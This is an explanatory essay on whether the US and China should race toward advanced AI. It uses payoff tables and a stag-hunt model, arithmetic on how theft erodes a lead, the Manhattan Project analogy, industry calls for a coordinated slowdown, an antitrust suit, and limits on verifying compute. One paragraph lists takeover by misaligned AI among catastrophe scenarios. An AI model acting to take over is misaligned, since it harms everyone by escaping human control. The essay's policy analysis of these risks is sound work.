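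A narrower capability can create the same dilemma, but the leader gains less. A government has a serious problem if its rival is a few months ahead at finding software flaws, but that lead doesn't necessarily let the rival dominate it.

### How the critics revise the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing assign the wrong values to the possible outcomes, and they change those values in three steps. The table gives the value of each outcome to one player.

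| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

One argument for holding back is that a race would leave both sides less time to prevent a catastrophe. It concerns five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths, including a takeover by misaligned AI, a tyrant's misuse of obedient AI, and a war that one country starts to stop another from getting AGI. Better engineering would mainly prevent the takeover. The other dangers also call for laws and treaties, which take time. Safety research would have less time too. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each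 generation of models before the next one replaces it.

They also argue that there is less to gain from racing alone. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a country that falls behind can steal the leader's model, copy its outputs or sabotage its data centres.

Finally, they point to the value of mutual restraint, because countries that hold back together can also agree on safety rules and check that the other side follows them. They say deterrence could help too, if each side threatened to sabotage any project that went too far, but they are unsure whether to recommend it because a mistaken accusation could lead to war.

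The last step matters most. Without it, racing is never worse than holding back, because both have a payoff of 3 if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being valuable and achievable, which many supporters of racing doubt. But a modest penalty for racing while the rival holds back would have a similar effect. If sanctions cut that payoff from 3 to 2, each side would prefer to hold back whenever the other did, even without the extra benefits of cooperation.

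The final row describes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each side now prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one third.

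### The case for racing anyway

Supporters of racing can accept the order of outcomes in the final row and still race, because holding back alone might be much worse than the zero assigned to it. If its value were −10, holding back would make sense only if the leader were about 85% sure that its rival would too. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* expresses this kind of fear when it argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

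They can add that if the rival will race anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the leader does. Joining the race then adds little danger and may stop the rival from dominating. Slowing down could also delay safety research, because researchers learn much about controlling advanced AI by studying advanced models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to join in. They saw little sign of a race between governments in 2025, when public investment in leading models was fairly small, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

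American officials have since talked more as if they were in a race. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Political speeches are weak evidence of what a government is doing, but they could persuade China that America won't hold back.

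The case for racing fails if a race is worse than the rival's victory, for example because a race is likely to end in human extinction. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their tables. Much of the dispute is about whether a race or a rival's victory would be worse, and game theory can't settle that.

The table also treats the two sides as equals, although one is usually ahead. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that allows for a gap. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the article, the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its supply of chips is cut. If so, the United States might get more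 restraint from China by sharing evidence of danger than by tightening export controls. But export controls could still slow China down if it kept racing.

The effect of holding back also depends on the size of the lead. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America's tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years, and concluded that the cost of safety measures was too small to matter. A six-week delay would use up 6% to 12% of a lead that long, but 20% to 35% of a lead of four to seven months, the lag that AISI measured for open models in hacking.

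### How theft shortens a lead

A leader can also lose its lead through theft. Suppose a rival would need 12 months on average either to match the leader's model by its own work or to steal it. The rates for the two routes add up, so the rival would catch up after six months on average. If it matches the model at a rate of λ_m per year and steals it at a rate of λ_s per year, the expected lead is 1/(λ_m + λ_s) years.

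The table uses this formula to compare what a leader might do. The figures are invented.

| The leader's choice | Rival's average wait by its own work | Rival's average wait by theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Works faster | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Works faster and neglects security | 24 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
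| Improves security | 12 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| Works faster and improves security | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months |

Working faster would have doubled the lead from 12 months to 24 without theft, but with theft it adds only two months. If the leader neglects security in its hurry, its lead is shorter than if it had changed nothing, and the rival steals a more advanced model than it otherwise could have.

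Theft by states is a realistic worry, because the leading AI companies have designed their security mainly to stop criminals. But to match the developer in every way, a rival that stole a model would also need enough chips to run it widely and enough skilled people to improve it, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

Supporters of racing reply that the leader should improve security rather than slow down. The table partly supports this, because a leader that works faster and improves security has the longest lead. But security takes time and staff that could have gone into faster work. Anthropic postponed its next training run in November 2026 partly to protect its weights better. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving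 its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. In its stock market filing, quoted by Tech Trenches, it warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

A delay like this can still protect the lead. If it took six weeks off the six-month lead in the first row but cut the rate of theft by 40%, the expected lead would rise slightly, to 6.1 months. The harder problem is that protection against the most capable states may not be ready until 2028 or 2029, and until then a leader that wants to race can't simply choose to be secure against them.

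### Eighteen days in June

The closest thing to a natural experiment began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 the next day, and Anthropic's customers got their access back on 1 July.

The R Street Institute argues that the 18 days without Anthropic's models boosted Chinese developers. Zhipu's founder took advantage by publicly lamenting the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". But R Street gives no usage figures, so it isn't clear how many customers switched to a Chinese model, or how many of them came back in July.

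OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, soon faced restrictions too. The government made it delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Zhipu couldn't have trained GLM 5.2 in a day as a response, so at most the company chose a good moment to release it. Eighteen days is also too short for a rival to build a new model, or for most large companies to change supplier and judge the result. Customers who did want to change could choose another American model.

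More importantly, the order restricted who could use the models but didn't stop Anthropic from building new ones, so the episode is weak evidence about what a developer would lose by pausing development. American developers also kept a technical lead after the withdrawal, since CAISI estimated that GLM 5.2 was about six months behind. A better test would follow customers in several countries for months before and after a longer restriction, and compare the restricted developer with an unrestricted one.

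### The German bomb

The atomic bomb is a better-documented example of people racing because they feared a rival. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. It warned President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one first, and its scientists included refugees from the Nazis.

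Germany's atomic bomb programme was far behind. In 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and kept the work small. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists hadn't even built a working reactor. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around that time because he no longer believed Germany was building a bomb. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. The United States then used the bomb against Japan, which was far from having its own.

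American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. They tested one in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had stolen its design from the Manhattan Project, which the United States had started in order to beat Germany to the bomb. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

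Fear alone was a poor guide to how close either rival was. So a government that races because of a rival should keep checking how far the rival has got, and decide in advance what it will do if the rival is behind. Otherwise the project can easily continue after the original reason for it has gone.

But this doesn't show that the race was a mistake when it began. Nobody in Washington could have known in 1942 how little Germany would achieve, and a Nazi bomb might have been a disaster. The Allies also slowed the German programme by attacking the Norwegian plant that supplied the heavy water its reactors needed.

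AI developers can judge their rivals more easily, because companies sell their models and outsiders test them. Outsiders can't test secret models, such as one a government builds for its army. Stolen AI may also help a rival much faster than the stolen bomb design helped the Soviets, who needed years to build a bomb from it.

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, fears that an arms race with China will push people into risks like the one taken by Manhattan Project scientists, who worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere but went ahead with it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes his comment, copied from the website of a statement by AI company employees. The scientists' calculations before the test had made such a fire look practically impossible, but AI developers have no comparable calculation for the dangers that worry Zhao.

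### Slowing down together

The statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. By early August, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems improve AI.

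The statement's signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he knew wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The statement says that intense competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma.

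In a stag hunt, a public statement can help by changing what each player expects of the others. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argues in his comment on the statement that coordination becomes possible once people in the United States, China and the AI companies can all see that the others want to slow down too. But the signatures give little evidence of what people in China want. On the first day, 533 of the 1,134 signers worked for Anthropic, and the other companies with the most signers were also American. And some signers would support restraint only on strict conditions. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors continue.

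Amodei went further on 12 September, proposing a three-step slowdown. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and governments would eventually try to include China. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected the proposal and that Chinese officials and state media were hostile to it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, China Daily compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint has some merit because, as The New Indian Express points out, Amodei wants America to slow down and to widen its lead over China at the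 same time.

An agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Amodei suggests the Cold War limits on nuclear missiles as a model. Satellites could count missiles, but from the outside, a data centre training a more powerful AI looks much like one answering users' questions. Even Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to verify because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to start preparing verification methods now.

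### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to slow down together may also break the law. On 18 September, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

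The plaintiffs point to the July statement and to the executives' support for Amodei's essay. Public statements of support aren't necessarily an agreement, and the July statement asked the government to act. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

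If the plaintiffs are right about the law, a company couldn't privately agree with its rivals to slow down. It could slow down alone and risk losing its lead, or wait for the government to restrain everyone. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for one. That is plausible for admitting independent evaluators, which each company can do by itself, but an agreed limit on how fast models improve looks much more like the kind of deal that antitrust law forbids.

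The suit also reflects wider suspicion of the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slowing development through regulation would protect Anthropic, because new companies couldn't afford to comply. Joint restraint might preserve the leaders' advantage over smaller competitors, while much of the burden fell on customers and newcomers. Exempting weaker models, as Amodei proposed for safety tests, could reduce this problem.

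### Restraint after a dangerous model exists

Governments that wait to restrain AI may find it much harder later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how they could lose the ability to do so even if they all wanted to. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but running the finished model may take only a few. Preventing people from training a dangerous model is therefore much easier than stopping them from using one that already exists.

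A leader that regretted building a dangerous model and deleted it couldn't convince its rivals that the model was gone, so they would still have a reason to build their own. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

Racing can therefore remove the option of holding back later, a drawback that the payoff tables leave out. For hacking, that option is already partly gone, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. It may last longer for other dangerous capabilities, such as designing a pathogen.

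Even preventing dangerous training gets harder over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 100 after a little over four years at the slowest rate, or after about 13 months at the fastest. Inspectors would have far more trouble finding 100 chips than 10,000.

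Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning alone could have justified restrictions at almost any time in the past decade, so it needs evidence of danger as well. He wants governments to track where AI chips are, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and develop ways to monitor how the chips are used, but he isn't asking for an immediate halt.

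Some supporters of racing might accept these measures, because chip tracking also makes it harder for a rival to smuggle chips. Inspections would be harder to agree on, since each country would have to let the other check sensitive military sites. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, which gives Barnett some hope.
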